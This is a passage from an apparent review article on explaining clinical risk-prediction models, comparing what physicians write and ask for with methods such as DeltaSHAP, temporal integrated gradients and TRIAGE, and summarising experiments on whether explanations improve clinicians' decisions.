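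In the German interviews, participants welcomed the SHAP chart when it matched what they expected, but ten of the 15 criticised the two-value anchor as too simple or of little added value, in one case because the internist "already knew that". An explanation that repeats what a physician believes is pleasant to read and may help her trust the system, but it gives her no new reason to change or keep her estimate.

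At the Charité, physicians often questioned their own assessment when the system disagreed with it. When they could not understand the disagreement, some went straight back to their own view, and one said that she ignored results she found absurd. In Pavia, clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had deliberately chosen cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. This doesn't show that the explanations misled anyone, because the cases with wrong predictions were probably harder and there was no comparison group without explanations. But clinicians who found the charts clear and helpful did not usually use them to detect errors.

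### What clinicians ask for and what they write

Stated wishes and written justifications overlap, but each includes things that the other lacks.

| Subject | Requests in interviews | Charité notes |
|---|---|---|
| Change over time | Tonekaboni and colleagues; Haas and colleagues; 10 of 14 in Rahman and colleagues | A recurring pattern |
| Normal ranges | Haas and colleagues | A recurring pattern |
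| History and overall condition | 9 of 14 in Rahman and colleagues | A recurring pattern, as in "fit patient" |
| Absent symptoms | No reported request | Very common |
| Certainty | Tonekaboni and colleagues; Röber and colleagues; 6 of 14 in Rahman and colleagues | Only as hedges about particular findings |
| How developers built and tested the model | 5 of 11 in Röber and colleagues | No counterpart |
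| Links to research | Samhammer and colleagues | Not among the recurring patterns |

The first three rows support the Charité finding. Clinicians in other hospitals and specialties, who had never seen those notes, said a feature list lacked some of the same things. But the numbers don't show what percentage of clinicians in general hold these views, because the samples are small, most of the researchers recruited through their own contacts or hospitals, and participants who didn't mention trends had not necessarily decided against them.

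The row on absent symptoms is the most surprising. Physicians constantly write "no fever" or "no DSA", yet none of these studies reports that anyone asked a model to do the same. Perhaps clinicians add these findings so automatically that they don't notice when a list omits them, or perhaps they prefer to check for fever themselves. The interviewers didn't raise the subject either. A developer who relied only on interviews would probably never learn that negations are a large part of how physicians justify an estimate.

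The last two rows, by contrast, cover information that clinicians want from a model but don't give each other. A nephrologist who writes to a colleague doesn't say where she trained or how often her estimates have been right, because the colleague knows her or can assume she is qualified. Clinicians can't assume this of a new risk model, so they ask about its training and accuracy. An explanation that perfectly imitated a physician's note would therefore still omit some of what they want.

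The physicians at the Charité come closest to supplying both kinds of evidence. Their published suggestions for improving the system don't mention trends, norms or absent symptoms, although the notes from the same experiment often do. The eight physicians who wrote the notes were probably among the 14 whom Samhammer and colleagues interviewed. But the publications don't link the notes to the interviews, so readers can't check whether a physician who wrote "creatinine rising" also thought the dashboard should have shown the rise.

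## Can a system produce explanations closer to a physician's?

Developers have built at least a prototype of most of what clinicians asked for in those interviews. Some systems label trends or explain why a score has gone up. Others attach guideline passages or expected treatments, and the newest ones write reasons in sentences. Most tests used past records or a small group of raters. Even a text that reads just like a physician's note can have little to do with how the model reached its score.

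### Naming the trend on the screen

The least ambitious approach is to improve the display without changing the model or its attributions. The final design in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (2020) has a bar for each group of related features instead of one for each feature. Pointing at a bar opens a box that lists the features in that group and describes any that represent a trend, for example "Cr has increased since minimum value" (Cr is creatinine). Selecting a predictor highlights it in a table of raw values and loads a graph of the measurements over time, which marks the points used to calculate the feature.

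The label shows whether a summed credit such as "creatinine: +20" reflects a high level or a rise. It is as faithful as the attribution behind it, because the model had a column for the rise since the minimum. The marked points are useful because they let a physician see which values the software compared and decide whether they were the right ones. But such a display can only label trends that the developers built in.

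### Explaining why the score went up

Ward staff often already know that a patient is ill and want to know what has changed. As Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeltaSHAP*, a risk of 40% is good news if it was 70% yesterday but alarming if it was 10%. Ordinary attributions explain why the risk is 40%, but not why it rose or fell to that level.

SHAP compares a patient with other patients. Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, instead compared the patient with the same patient a few hours earlier. Their model reads laboratory results and vital signs in order of time and keeps updating the risk of death in hospital. To explain a rise since the doctor's last visit, the software makes a copy of the record in which each value measured since then gives way to the last value from before the visit. For example, a temperature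 might be 99 °F at noon, 100.1 at 1 pm, 100.2 at 2 pm and 100.9 at 3 pm. If the doctor last looked in at 1:30, the copy reads 99, 100.1, 100.1, 100.1. The software then moves from the copy to the real record in small steps and works out at each step how steeply the risk responds to each value. The credit for value *i* is

$$a_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha (x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

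where *x* is the real record, *b* is the copy, *p* is the predicted risk and *α* runs from 0 (the copy) to 1 (the real record). The intermediate steps matter because the risk may respond only near a threshold. Changing a temperature of 102 °F slightly may make no difference to the risk, but the path up from 98 °F crosses the fever threshold of 100.4 °F.

If a value hasn't changed, the factor in front of the integral is zero, so the value gets no credit. This fixes the problem in the earlier creatinine example, where SHAP gave a latest value of 1.9 a credit of +16 whether the patient was worsening, stable or improving. With the patient's previous value as the baseline, 1.9 gets +20 after a rise from 1.4, zero if the previous value was also 1.9, and −8 after a fall from 2.1.

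Hardt and colleagues tested the method, called temporal integrated gradients, on records from MIMIC-III, a public archive from a Boston hospital. An alert went off when a patient's risk of death reached at least 20% and at least 1.5 times its level 12 hours after admission. For each of 40 alerts, every explanation method selected three recent results. One intensive-care doctor and two medical students judged together whether each result indicated that the patient had deteriorated. They accepted 57% of the results selected by temporal integrated gradients, 31% of those selected by ordinary gradients and 24% of those picked at random. However, they also accepted 52% of those selected by a simple odds ratio, which measures how strongly a result is associated with death across all patients. The confidence intervals for the odds ratio and temporal integrated gradients overlap almost completely.

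One case, a patient with presumed sepsis whose risk rose from 62.3% to 86.2%, suggests what temporal integrated gradients add. A version of the odds ratio that allows for earlier results picked a temperature of 102.8 °F, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%. All three had been abnormal before, and the oxygen level probably counted only because it is typical of patients on a ventilator. Temporal integrated gradients picked the low urine output and two blood pressures, 55 and 74 mmHg. Neither pressure would normally be an emergency, but they had been 72 and 95 for hours before that. The raters accepted all three findings, presumably because they too compared the readings with the patient's own normal values.

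The explanations made sense partly because of choices made beforehand. Hardt and colleagues allowed only laboratory tests that clinicians find easy to interpret, which excluded the variation in red-cell size, apparently one of the five most important features of the Charité's infection model. They also used one model to raise the alerts and others to explain them, and they acknowledge that the explanations may therefore not be faithful to the alerts. If the alerting model relied on variation in red-cell size, the explanations would not have shown this to physicians.

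### DeltaSHAP, step by step

DeltaSHAP applies Shapley's rule to the change between two consecutive predictions. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the record with the newest measurements and again without them. The difference, Δ, is the change to explain.
2. List the features that someone actually measured at the newest time point. All other features get zero.
3. Put the listed features into a random order, and repeat this until there are 25 orders.
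4. Go through each order, adding one new value at a time and noting how much the output changes. A feature whose turn has not yet come keeps its last earlier value.
5. Average the changes for each feature over the 25 orders.
6. Rescale the averages so that they add up to exactly Δ.

In symbols, with *N* orders *π*, and *S* for the features that come before *j* in an order, steps 5 and 6 are

$$\hat\phi_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(S_{\pi,j}\cup\{j\}) - v(S_{\pi,j})\bigr], \qquad \phi_j = \hat\phi_j\,\frac{\Delta}{\sum_k \hat\phi_k}$$

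where *v(S)* is the change in the output when only the new values in *S* have arrived. The arithmetic is the same as in the first example of Shapley values, where creatinine got +18 and CRP +12. If the starting 10% is this patient's risk this morning instead of the average risk, those points show how much each new result has added since this morning.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will deteriorate within 24 hours, using 2.5 million predictions from MIMIC-III. They removed the quarter of the new measurements that an explanation ranked highest, one after another, and recorded how much the output changed. If the ranking is faithful, removing these measurements should change the output a lot, and removing the lowest-ranked quarter should change it little. The table gives the average change in hundredths of a percentage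 point.

| Method | Removing the top quarter (higher is better) | Removing the bottom quarter (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaSHAP | 22.6 | 3.0 |
| DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method | 14.0 | 14.4 |
| LIME | 8.2 | 21.6 |
| GradSHAP, a common variant of SHAP | 6.2 | 19.7 |
| DeltaSHAP with zeros for values not yet added | 8.5 | 18.9 |

DeltaSHAP moved the output 62% more than the next-best method, DeepLIFT. It came first on 10 of 12 measures across this task and a second one on sepsis. It was also the fastest, at about 0.02 seconds per explanation, so a ward monitor could run it continuously.

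Most of DeltaSHAP's advantage comes from carrying the last value forward, as the bottom row shows. If values not yet updated are set to zero instead of keeping their earlier values, DeltaSHAP falls behind six of its eight competitors. Carrying the last value forward is medically sensible, since a creatinine of zero is impossible. But the test also carried the last value forward for every measurement it removed, so it favours a method that does the same. The number of orders hardly matters, and a single random order gave 22.1.

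It is less clear whether clinicians would find DeltaSHAP's results sensible. The evidence consists of case studies that Kim and colleagues interpreted themselves. In one, the top-ranked feature was a fall in oxygen saturation from 92% to 60%, which any method should find. They also note that DeltaSHAP may miss delayed effects of earlier measurements. DeltaSHAP compares only neighbouring time points, so if creatinine rises by 0.1 at every visit for a year, each explanation will show only a small rise, even after the value has doubled. Hardt's method can compare against any chosen earlier time, which suits a transplant clinic better.

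Both methods also leave out stable values, because a method that explains changes gives them zero credit. The Charité physicians, however, wrote "stable" very often.

### Guideline passages and expected treatments

Chari, Acharya and colleagues added medical knowledge to an ordinary SHAP list in *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models* (2023). Their model uses only age group, sex and diagnosis codes to estimate the risk that a person with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes will develop chronic kidney disease within about a year. For each important diagnosis, the software uses a template to write a question, such as "What can be done for Essential Hypertension?" BERT, a small language model, then searches the American Diabetes Association's 2021 standards of care for a passage that answers it, and the dashboard shows that passage with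 its source.

For 71 questions about diagnoses, the first passage was relevant 47% of the time. A filter based on medical vocabularies barely changed that figure but raised the share of relevant passages among the first five from 38% to 42%. For six questions about diabetes drugs, the first passage was relevant in about 91% of cases, possibly because the guideline mentions drugs by name. BERT is very small by current standards, and a newer language model would very likely find better passages, so the low relevance for diagnoses is not the main problem.

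The comments of the four clinicians who tried the dashboard are more informative. All of them saw value in linking the risk to the patient's other conditions and to the guideline, and one reported learning something about coeliac disease and abdominal pain in people with diabetes. But one clinician asked, "how does a skull fracture elevate CKD [chronic kidney disease] risk?" No guideline can answer that, because a guideline describes what is known medically about a condition, not why this model gave the condition weight. For high blood pressure, the medical explanation and the model's reason coincide, because high blood pressure damages the kidneys. For a skull fracture, a well-chosen guideline passage could make an accidental pattern in the data look like established medical knowledge.

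The clinicians also asked how the patient's kidney filtration and average blood sugar had changed over time. A dashboard can show both, but the model's inputs included no laboratory values, so these trends would give information about the patient without explaining the score.

Loreaux and colleagues, whose two bypass patients were discussed earlier, add the treatments a patient will probably receive. One neural network uses data from the first 24 hours of an intensive care stay to estimate the risk of death there and the probability of each of 13 treatments. The Charité notes also mention possible future events. The estimates vary in quality, with an AUC-ROC of 0.90 for antibiotics, 0.82 for death and only 0.63 for mechanical ventilation, which is probably among the treatments a doctor would most want to know about.

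All 14 estimates come from one shared summary of the patient's data, but the estimate for death does not use the estimates for treatment. When the display shows "low risk, transfusion likely", these are therefore separate predictions, and the model has not calculated what the risk would be without the transfusion. Loreaux and colleagues had not yet tried the display with clinicians.

### Attributions put into words

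Systems can produce written reasons in very different ways. A program may restate a model's attributions in words, a language model may make the prediction itself and write out its reasoning as it does so, or a separate program may write an argument for a score it did not help produce. Any of these methods could produce the sentence "creatinine has doubled since May, which suggests rejection", and a reader can't tell from the sentence which method produced it or what would make it wrong.

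Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained CHiRPE, a system that restates attributions, on 943 transcripts of interviews that assess young people's risk of psychosis. The interview covers 15 groups of symptoms, such as suspiciousness or ideas of guilt, in a fixed order. The software splits each transcript by symptom group, and a language model summarises each piece in the third person. A classifier then labels each summary as high-risk or healthy, and the majority label becomes the prediction for the whole transcript. CHiRPE's accuracy was about 91%. A version without the splitting and summarising reached 84%, the same as labelling everyone high-risk, since 84% of the transcripts were high-risk.

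SHAP then assigns a credit to every word of the summaries. The software averages these credits for each symptom group and shows the averages as bars. It also selects the sentence with the highest average credit towards high risk. Finally, another language model rewrites that sentence and its neighbours as a short narrative and adds a quotation from the interview.

Twenty-eight clinical experts, including psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants, rated how interpretable each format was on a scale from 1 to 5. A bar chart of single words scored 2.18, a text with coloured words 2.50, the symptom bars 3.71, the selected sentence 4.25, and the bars with a narrative 4.32. Five raters also judged how well each format fitted clinical reasoning on a scale from 1 to 7, and gave the single words 2.0 and the combination of bars and narrative 6.0. The gap between the single words and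 the combination is too wide to be due to chance, but the combination's small lead over the selected sentence in interpretability may well be.

This is good evidence that clinicians prefer explanations at the level of symptoms, at least when the input is a conversation. It doesn't show that the narratives are accurate. The questionnaire asked about interpretability, not accuracy, and an automated check found that 6.76% of the narratives' statements contradicted the source. Language models are used both before and after the classifier. An error in the first summary can mislead the classifier as well as the reader, so the explanation may be faithful to the prediction but wrong about the patient. The final narrative can also introduce errors, though these mislead only the reader. The selected sentence, which the clinicians liked about as much, avoids this second risk because it is shown unchanged.

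### Reasons from the model that makes the prediction

If a language model writes its reasons before giving a score, the score can depend on those reasons. But two recent projects found that this order doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation.

*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents REVEAL, a system that predicts type 2 diabetes from clinical notes. A language model with 8 billion parameters writes ten answers, each with an explanation. A smaller model scores how likely each answer is to be correct, and the majority among the highest-scoring answers becomes the prediction. REVEAL explained its predictions, but they were not much better than guessing. On one hospital's notes its AUC-ROC was 0.58, compared with 0.65 for a small language model trained to answer only "true" or "false" and 0.72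 for a network that analyses the order of events in the notes. On a second hospital's notes the figures were 0.53, 0.64 and 0.67.

The researchers then gave the 8-billion-parameter model prompts that contained nothing about a person except race, ethnicity or gender. Some answers cited US health authorities and described diabetes as more common among non-Hispanic white people, while others correctly described it as more common among Black and Hispanic people. The answers also contradicted each other on whether women or men are at lower risk. When a model can produce a confident reason for either answer, the reason is weak evidence of what led to the answer. A full set of notes might constrain the model more than these deliberately bare prompts did.

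Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, found a similar pattern in intensive care records. They had gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, predict which of 3,228 patients would die in hospital. When it answered directly, its confidence varied from patient to patient. When it reasoned first, its confidence never fell below 99.98%, so the scores were useless for ranking patients. In 72% of cases the reasoning text ended in a verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, and the answer repeated it. In ten attempts at one patient, one text listed only signs of deterioration and predicted death, while another, equally coherent on its own, listed only signs of recovery and predicted survival. In one sense such a text is entirely faithful, because the answer follows from it. But which text the model writes depends partly on chance, and a physician can't tell this from reading only one of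 them.

TRIAGE, the system that Jang and colleagues built in response, has to argue both sides. It writes the evidence for survival and the evidence for death, in either order, and then gives its answer at once as a single symbol, 0 or 1, without a verdict in between. The risk score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two symbols:

$$p(\text{death}) = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_0}+e^{\ell_1}}$$

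where ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are the model's raw scores for 0 and 1. To create training examples, a stronger language model took each patient's record, assumed one outcome and listed only the findings that supported it, then did the same for the other outcome. If nothing supported an outcome, it left that part blank. A small model with 4 billion parameters learned to imitate these texts. A second round of training rewarded it for giving higher scores to patients who died than to patients who survived.

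Jang and colleagues measure success mainly by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the event, and recall is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores roughly the percentage of patients who have the event. On P12, a dataset of about 12,000 intensive-care stays, TRIAGE scored 59.0 and GPT-5.1 scored 49.3. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025 and was not trained on these patients, so the gap is better evidence of the value of training than of what current general models can do. Specialised models that give no reasons are a fairer comparison. The best of them scored 58.3, so giving reasons did not reduce accuracy in this case.

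The structure of the reasons mattered too. After the first round of training, the two-sided version scored 56.4, a version that gave only the answer scored 53.4, and one trained on one-sided reasons scored 43.1. Clinicians rated the two-sided texts 0.62 points more helpful than the one-sided ones, but no more correct.

Jang and colleagues also tested faithfulness directly on 1,000 patients. They selected sentences from the part of the text that supported the predicted outcome, erased the measurements cited there from the record, and ran the model again. The more they erased, the less the new predictions agreed with the original ones, until agreement fell below chance, meaning that the model tended to reverse its ranking. Erasing the same number of measurements at random made almost no difference. When the model rewrote its reasons after a targeted erasure, most sentences that had lost their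 evidence disappeared, while most of the others stayed. Only 1.3% of the texts cited a feature or value not in the record.

This is much stronger evidence than a reader's impression, and few of the systems described here have anything comparable. It establishes that the score depends on the measurements the text cites, but not that it depends on them for the stated reason or on them alone. TRIAGE can use the whole record when it gives its answer, including how often a measurement was taken, even if the text doesn't mention it. A researcher could test whether the interpretation matters by changing only a sentence in the text, for instance from "urine output is recovering" to "urine output remains low", and checking whether the score changes.

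A physician would also usually explain why the evidence for one outcome outweighs the evidence for the other, but TRIAGE only sets out both sides and then gives a number. Jang and colleagues removed that explanation on purpose because a written verdict pushed the scores to extremes. A balanced text isn't especially close to what physicians write either, since the high-scoring Charité notes contained hardly any reassuring facts.

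### An argument for another model's score

A hospital that is reluctant to replace a risk model it has already validated can add a separate explainer instead. *Explaining alerts from a pediatric risk prediction model using clinical text* (2025) describes one for pCART, a score that warns of deterioration in hospitalized children. Using 39,406 admissions to a children's hospital in Wisconsin, the researchers trained a second model to predict from the preceding 12 hours of clinical notes whether pCART would flag a child. The explainer highlights the phrases that most influenced that prediction, such as "rapid breathing", "grunting", "distension" and "fall risk".

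The first two are what a paediatrician would mention, and a plain list of vital signs would not include grunting. However, the phrases explain the second model, so they show which words in the notes tend to accompany an alert, which may differ from what raised the score. The second model's AUC-ROC for predicting the alerts was 0.805, so it distinguishes most alerts from non-alerts, but not all. For some alerts, it would have found little in the notes to suggest one, and it is unclear what the highlighted phrases mean in those cases.

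False alerts are the bigger concern. The notes on a sick child nearly always contain something worrying, so an explainer can find support for an alert that came from a faulty sensor. The same problem applies to any general language model that is given a patient's file and told to justify a risk score of 70%. It will probably write a good argument, but it could have done the same for a score of 20%. A simple test would be to give the explainer wrong scores on purpose and see whether its arguments become less convincing. If they don't, physicians can't use how convincing an argument is to decide whether to believe the score.

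### The six patterns again

Explicit description is the easiest to generate of the six patterns in the Charité notes. Every system here can name a parameter and its value, and TRIAGE rarely makes a mistake in doing so. Comparisons with a norm are almost as easy when the norm is a published range. Comparing a patient's values with earlier ones is harder, but Hardt's method does this in effect, as it did with the blood pressures of the patient with sepsis.

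Explanations can also include trends. A developer can label them, attribute a rise in risk to them or have a language model describe them. In one of its published examples, TRIAGE describes a patient's urine output rising from 5–30 ml an hour to 300–400 ml an hour and counts this in favour of survival. Choosing the period to examine and giving due weight to a value that has not changed remain difficult.

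Researchers have studied absent and uncertain findings much less. A language model can easily write "no fever", but none of these studies measured how often a system mentioned a relevant absence or whether it picked the right one. An explanation's format can also make absences hard to convey. TRIAGE works from measurements, so it could infer "no fever" from a temperature but could not report that the patient has no cough. Highlighted phrases can mislead, since a marked "distension" might come from a sentence that reads "no distension". Hedges such as "possible infection" are even harder to handle, because software often misread them in the Charité notes.

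Language models now write interpretations such as "improving" or "stable" fluently. For a patient who later died, TRIAGE treated a very high potassium as a bad sign and its fall to 4.3 as a good one, and two clinicians reviewed that interpretation. Two reviewed examples are weak evidence for trusting thousands of such judgements, especially as the clinicians who rated TRIAGE's texts found them more helpful but not more correct.

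Systems are furthest from producing explanations based on a judgement of the whole patient. CHiRPE comes closer by moving from single words to groups of symptoms, but it still treats one group at a time. A language model that read the entire file could write "fit patient" or "probably not taking his tablets", but the score might not depend on that judgement. To find out, a developer would have to delete the mentions of a cycling holiday or missed appointments and run the model again. TRIAGE passed a test of this kind for laboratory values and vital signs, where it is obvious what to delete. It is much less obvious for an overall impression, which rests on dozens of small remarks.

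## Do fuller explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Clinicians tend to like fuller explanations and sometimes follow a system's advice more closely when given them. There is much less evidence that explanations make clinicians' decisions more accurate, and little that they help clinicians notice when a model is wrong. A study that measures one of these four outcomes reveals little about the others. For example, a doctor could like a well-written argument for a wrong estimate, follow it, and make a worse decision with more confidence.

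### Ordering blood before an operation

Before many operations, a doctor has to decide how much blood to have ready. For *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), researchers in South Korea and the United States gave written cases to 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before surgery. The clinicians made a decision, saw a decision-support system's advice, and decided again. The advice came in three formats, each used for six cases: the result alone, the result with SHAP, and the result with SHAP and a clinical explanation. The researchers varied the order of the formats so that practice or fatigue would not favour one of them.

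They measured acceptance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first answer towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

The weight of advice is 0 if a person ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it fully. Suppose a doctor plans to give 2 units of blood, the system recommends 6, and she settles on 5. She has moved 3 of the 4 units toward the recommendation, so the weight of advice is 0.75, whether or not the change made her decision more accurate. If the patient needs 6 units, the advice cut the doctor's error from 4 units to 1, but if the patient needs 3, it doubled her error from 1 unit to 2.

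| Group | Clinicians | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63 | about 0.50 | about 0.61 | about 0.73 | |
| Faculty (senior doctors) | 11 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.001 |
| Fellows | 9 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.135 |
| Residents (in specialist training) | 43 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.004 |
| Medical departments | 24 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.001 |
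| Surgical departments | 20 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.670 |
| Emergency departments | 14 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.001 |

The group sizes are those that make the published subgroup averages for usability consistent with the overall averages. The top row shows averages weighted by these sizes. Five clinicians from other departments are not listed separately.

SHAP and the clinical text each increased acceptance by about the same amount. The change was largest for faculty, who moved only a third of the way towards the model's result when shown it alone, but nearly three-quarters of the way when shown the full explanation, as far as residents did. The format had no detectable effect in surgical departments. Small sample size alone can't explain this, because the effect was clear among only 14 emergency clinicians.

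Clinicians in the surgical departments liked the explanations but hardly gave the advice more weight because of them. Their average satisfaction with the explanation rose from 18.0 with the result alone to 25.7 with SHAP and 31.0 with the clinical text, much as in the other departments. Among all 63 clinicians, usability likewise rose from 60.3 to 68.5 and then 72.7 out of 100, and higher ratings were associated with greater acceptance. The extra text barely changed ratings of unnecessary complexity.

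The clinicians never saw the clinical text without SHAP, so nobody knows whether the text would have worked as well alone. The fullest format also gave them the most to read, which may itself be reassuring. If a clinician writes the text for each case, its effect comes from adding a colleague's reasoning to the model's output, and a hospital would still need software that can write such text.

Part of the appeal may be that the explanation is in words. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), members of the public and medical students found explanations from Occlusion-1 easier to understand and more trustworthy than those from SHAP. Occlusion-1 is a simpler attribution method that removes one feature at a time. When the researchers accounted for format, only the Occlusion-1 text did better than the SHAP chart, which suggests that people liked the text more than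 the method.

The weight of advice doesn't measure whether the orders for blood improved. A weight of 0.73 is better than 0.50 if the system's advice was good, but a hospital with a faulty system would be better off with the faculty's original 0.34.

### Closer to the model but no more accurate

The Charité study did compare physicians' estimates with what happened to the patients. The table gives the AUC-ROC for the 120 patients. Roller and colleagues published the figures for rejection and graft loss in 2022 and those for infection in 2023.

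| Endpoint | Model | Physicians alone | Physicians with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 0.747 | 0.641 | 0.631 |
| Graft loss | 0.942 | 0.807 | 0.778 |
| Infection | 0.719 | 0.630 | 0.622 |

The model ranked the patients better than the physicians did for all three endpoints, most clearly for graft loss (p = 0.005). Physicians who saw its score and list of features did no better than physicians who saw neither. The small drops in their performance may well be due to chance.

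Yet the physicians' estimates did move towards the model's. Without the model, their estimates were on average 6.3 points higher than its score, and with it the average difference was almost zero. Part of this movement could not have improved the AUC-ROC, which depends only on how the patients are ranked. If every physician lowered every estimate by six points, the average gap would almost disappear, but the ranking would stay the same.

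The model flagged 14 of the 25 rejections, along with 29 patients who had no rejection. Unaided physicians gave a risk above 50% in 12 of the 25 cases. Seven of the model's 14 correct warnings concerned patients whom the unaided physicians had missed, but the physicians who saw those warnings agreed with only two. Altogether, the physicians with the model identified eight rejections, four fewer than those without it, though they also raised fewer false alarms (12 instead of 16). Different physicians assessed each patient in the two rounds, so these figures don't show individuals changing their minds. But a list of features evidently did not persuade the physicians in most of the cases where the model could have helped.

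Junior physicians predicted more accurately with the model, while senior physicians predicted less accurately. For rejection, the juniors' AUC-ROC rose from 0.571 to 0.755 with the model, while the seniors' fell from 0.713 to 0.487, which is no better than guessing. For graft loss, the juniors' AUC-ROC rose from 0.807 to 0.828 and the seniors' fell from 0.811 to 0.732. Roller and colleagues suggest that junior physicians may be more open to new technology and seniors more confident in their own opinion.

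But each group assessed only 60 patients in a round, with about a dozen rejections among them. With so few rejections, an AUC-ROC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about ±0.18. The juniors' improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.075). The seniors did not simply ignore the dashboard, since the spread of their differences from the model shrank almost as much as the juniors' did.

The study had no group that saw the score without the features, so the results would look the same whether the explanations did nothing or helped a little while the score itself did harm.

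### The same advice with and without reasons

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to give the same advice with and without it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) did this with 86 intensive-care doctors. The doctors read sepsis cases and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, they saw no further information, what other doctors had prescribed, a model's recommended dose, or the model's dose with a simple list of important features.

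The model's advice alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with no advice, and advice with the feature list shifted it by 85 ml an hour. The vasopressor dose shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram a minute with or without the list. The explanation added no detectable influence, and the doctors took about 80 seconds per case either way. Several said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible.

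In the intensive care experiment, doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. The average rating was about 2 out of 5. In the blood-ordering experiment, doctors who gave higher ratings were also more likely to accept the advice. The two experiments used different tasks and questionnaires, so it isn't clear why their results differ, but the intensive care result is a reason not to use satisfaction surveys to measure how much explanations influence doctors. Nagendran and colleagues could measure influence on the doses doctors chose, but not whether those doses were right, because there is no agreed correct dose for such patients.

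*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used the insulin dose chosen by three specialists as the reference answer. Its explanations were also closer to medical reasoning than an ordinary SHAP list. They included the joint effect of two features, such as a recent insulin dose and the blood glucose that followed it, and three experts supplied rules to bring the explanations closer to medical knowledge. One rule discouraged explanations that treated a rise in glucose as a reason for less insulin. After these changes, the overlap between the ten leading reasons and those chosen by experts rose from 58.6% to 80.6%.

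Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 patients, first unaided, later with the model's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation.

| Measure | Unaided | With the model's dose | With dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the specialists' dose (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Clinicians did clearly better with the full system than with no help, and most of the benefit went to junior clinicians. But the improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, even though clinicians' confidence rose at each step. They saw the same patients three times, at least a week apart, and always received the explained advice last, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

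The experts' rules changed the explanation but not the insulin model, so if the model really lowers the dose when glucose rises, the new explanation may hide this.

In the third experiment, *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues recruited 35 neurosurgeons and trainees in Canada in 2021 and 2022. For each of 25 brain scans, the participants judged whether the tumour was of the most aggressive grade. They judged again after seeing the model's prediction, and once more after seeing a colour map of the image regions that had influenced it. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. It rose to 88.5% with the colour map, but this further gain could easily be chance (p = 0.35). The model alone scored 88.0%.

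The doctors changed 44 of their 759 complete sets of answers after seeing the prediction, always to match it, and 36 of these changes were right. They made only 13 more changes after seeing the colour map, nine right and four wrong. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the maps' lack of explicit reasons or descriptions of clinical features. A coloured patch shows where the model detected something, but not what it detected or why that would suggest an aggressive tumour. A fuller explanation might do better.

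Even so, 23 of the 35 participants wanted an explanation in fewer than 30% of cases, and they were more likely to want one when the model disagreed with them. This seems a sensible use of a doctor's time, and it suggests that an average over every case may understate how much explanations help in the few cases where a doctor needs one.

Jin's experiment was one of only eight studies (15.7%) that the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated as having a low risk of bias.

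### When the advice is wrong

An explanation could be useful without raising average accuracy much if it helped doctors catch a model's errors. Jin and colleagues' published counts let us check this by separating the answers given when the model was right from those given when it was wrong.

| Model's prediction | Doctors right, unaided | With the prediction | With prediction and colour map |
|---|---|---|---|
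| Right (670 answers) | 86% | 91% | 92% |
| Wrong (89 answers) | 56% | 47% | 48% |

When the model was wrong, the doctors gave eight fewer correct answers with its prediction than without it, and adding the colour map raised the total by one. The percentages in the lower row are rough because they come from only three scans, but they don't suggest that the maps helped the doctors notice the model's mistakes.

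In a much larger imaging experiment, published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants cases of respiratory failure with chest X-rays and asked them whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For half of them, the model's answers came with heatmaps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, baseline accuracy was about 73%. Answers from a reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them.

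The researchers also trained some models to be biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted the bones, where low density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs. A clinician who understood the heatmaps would have ignored the model's answer. But biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing the heatmaps did not restore it.

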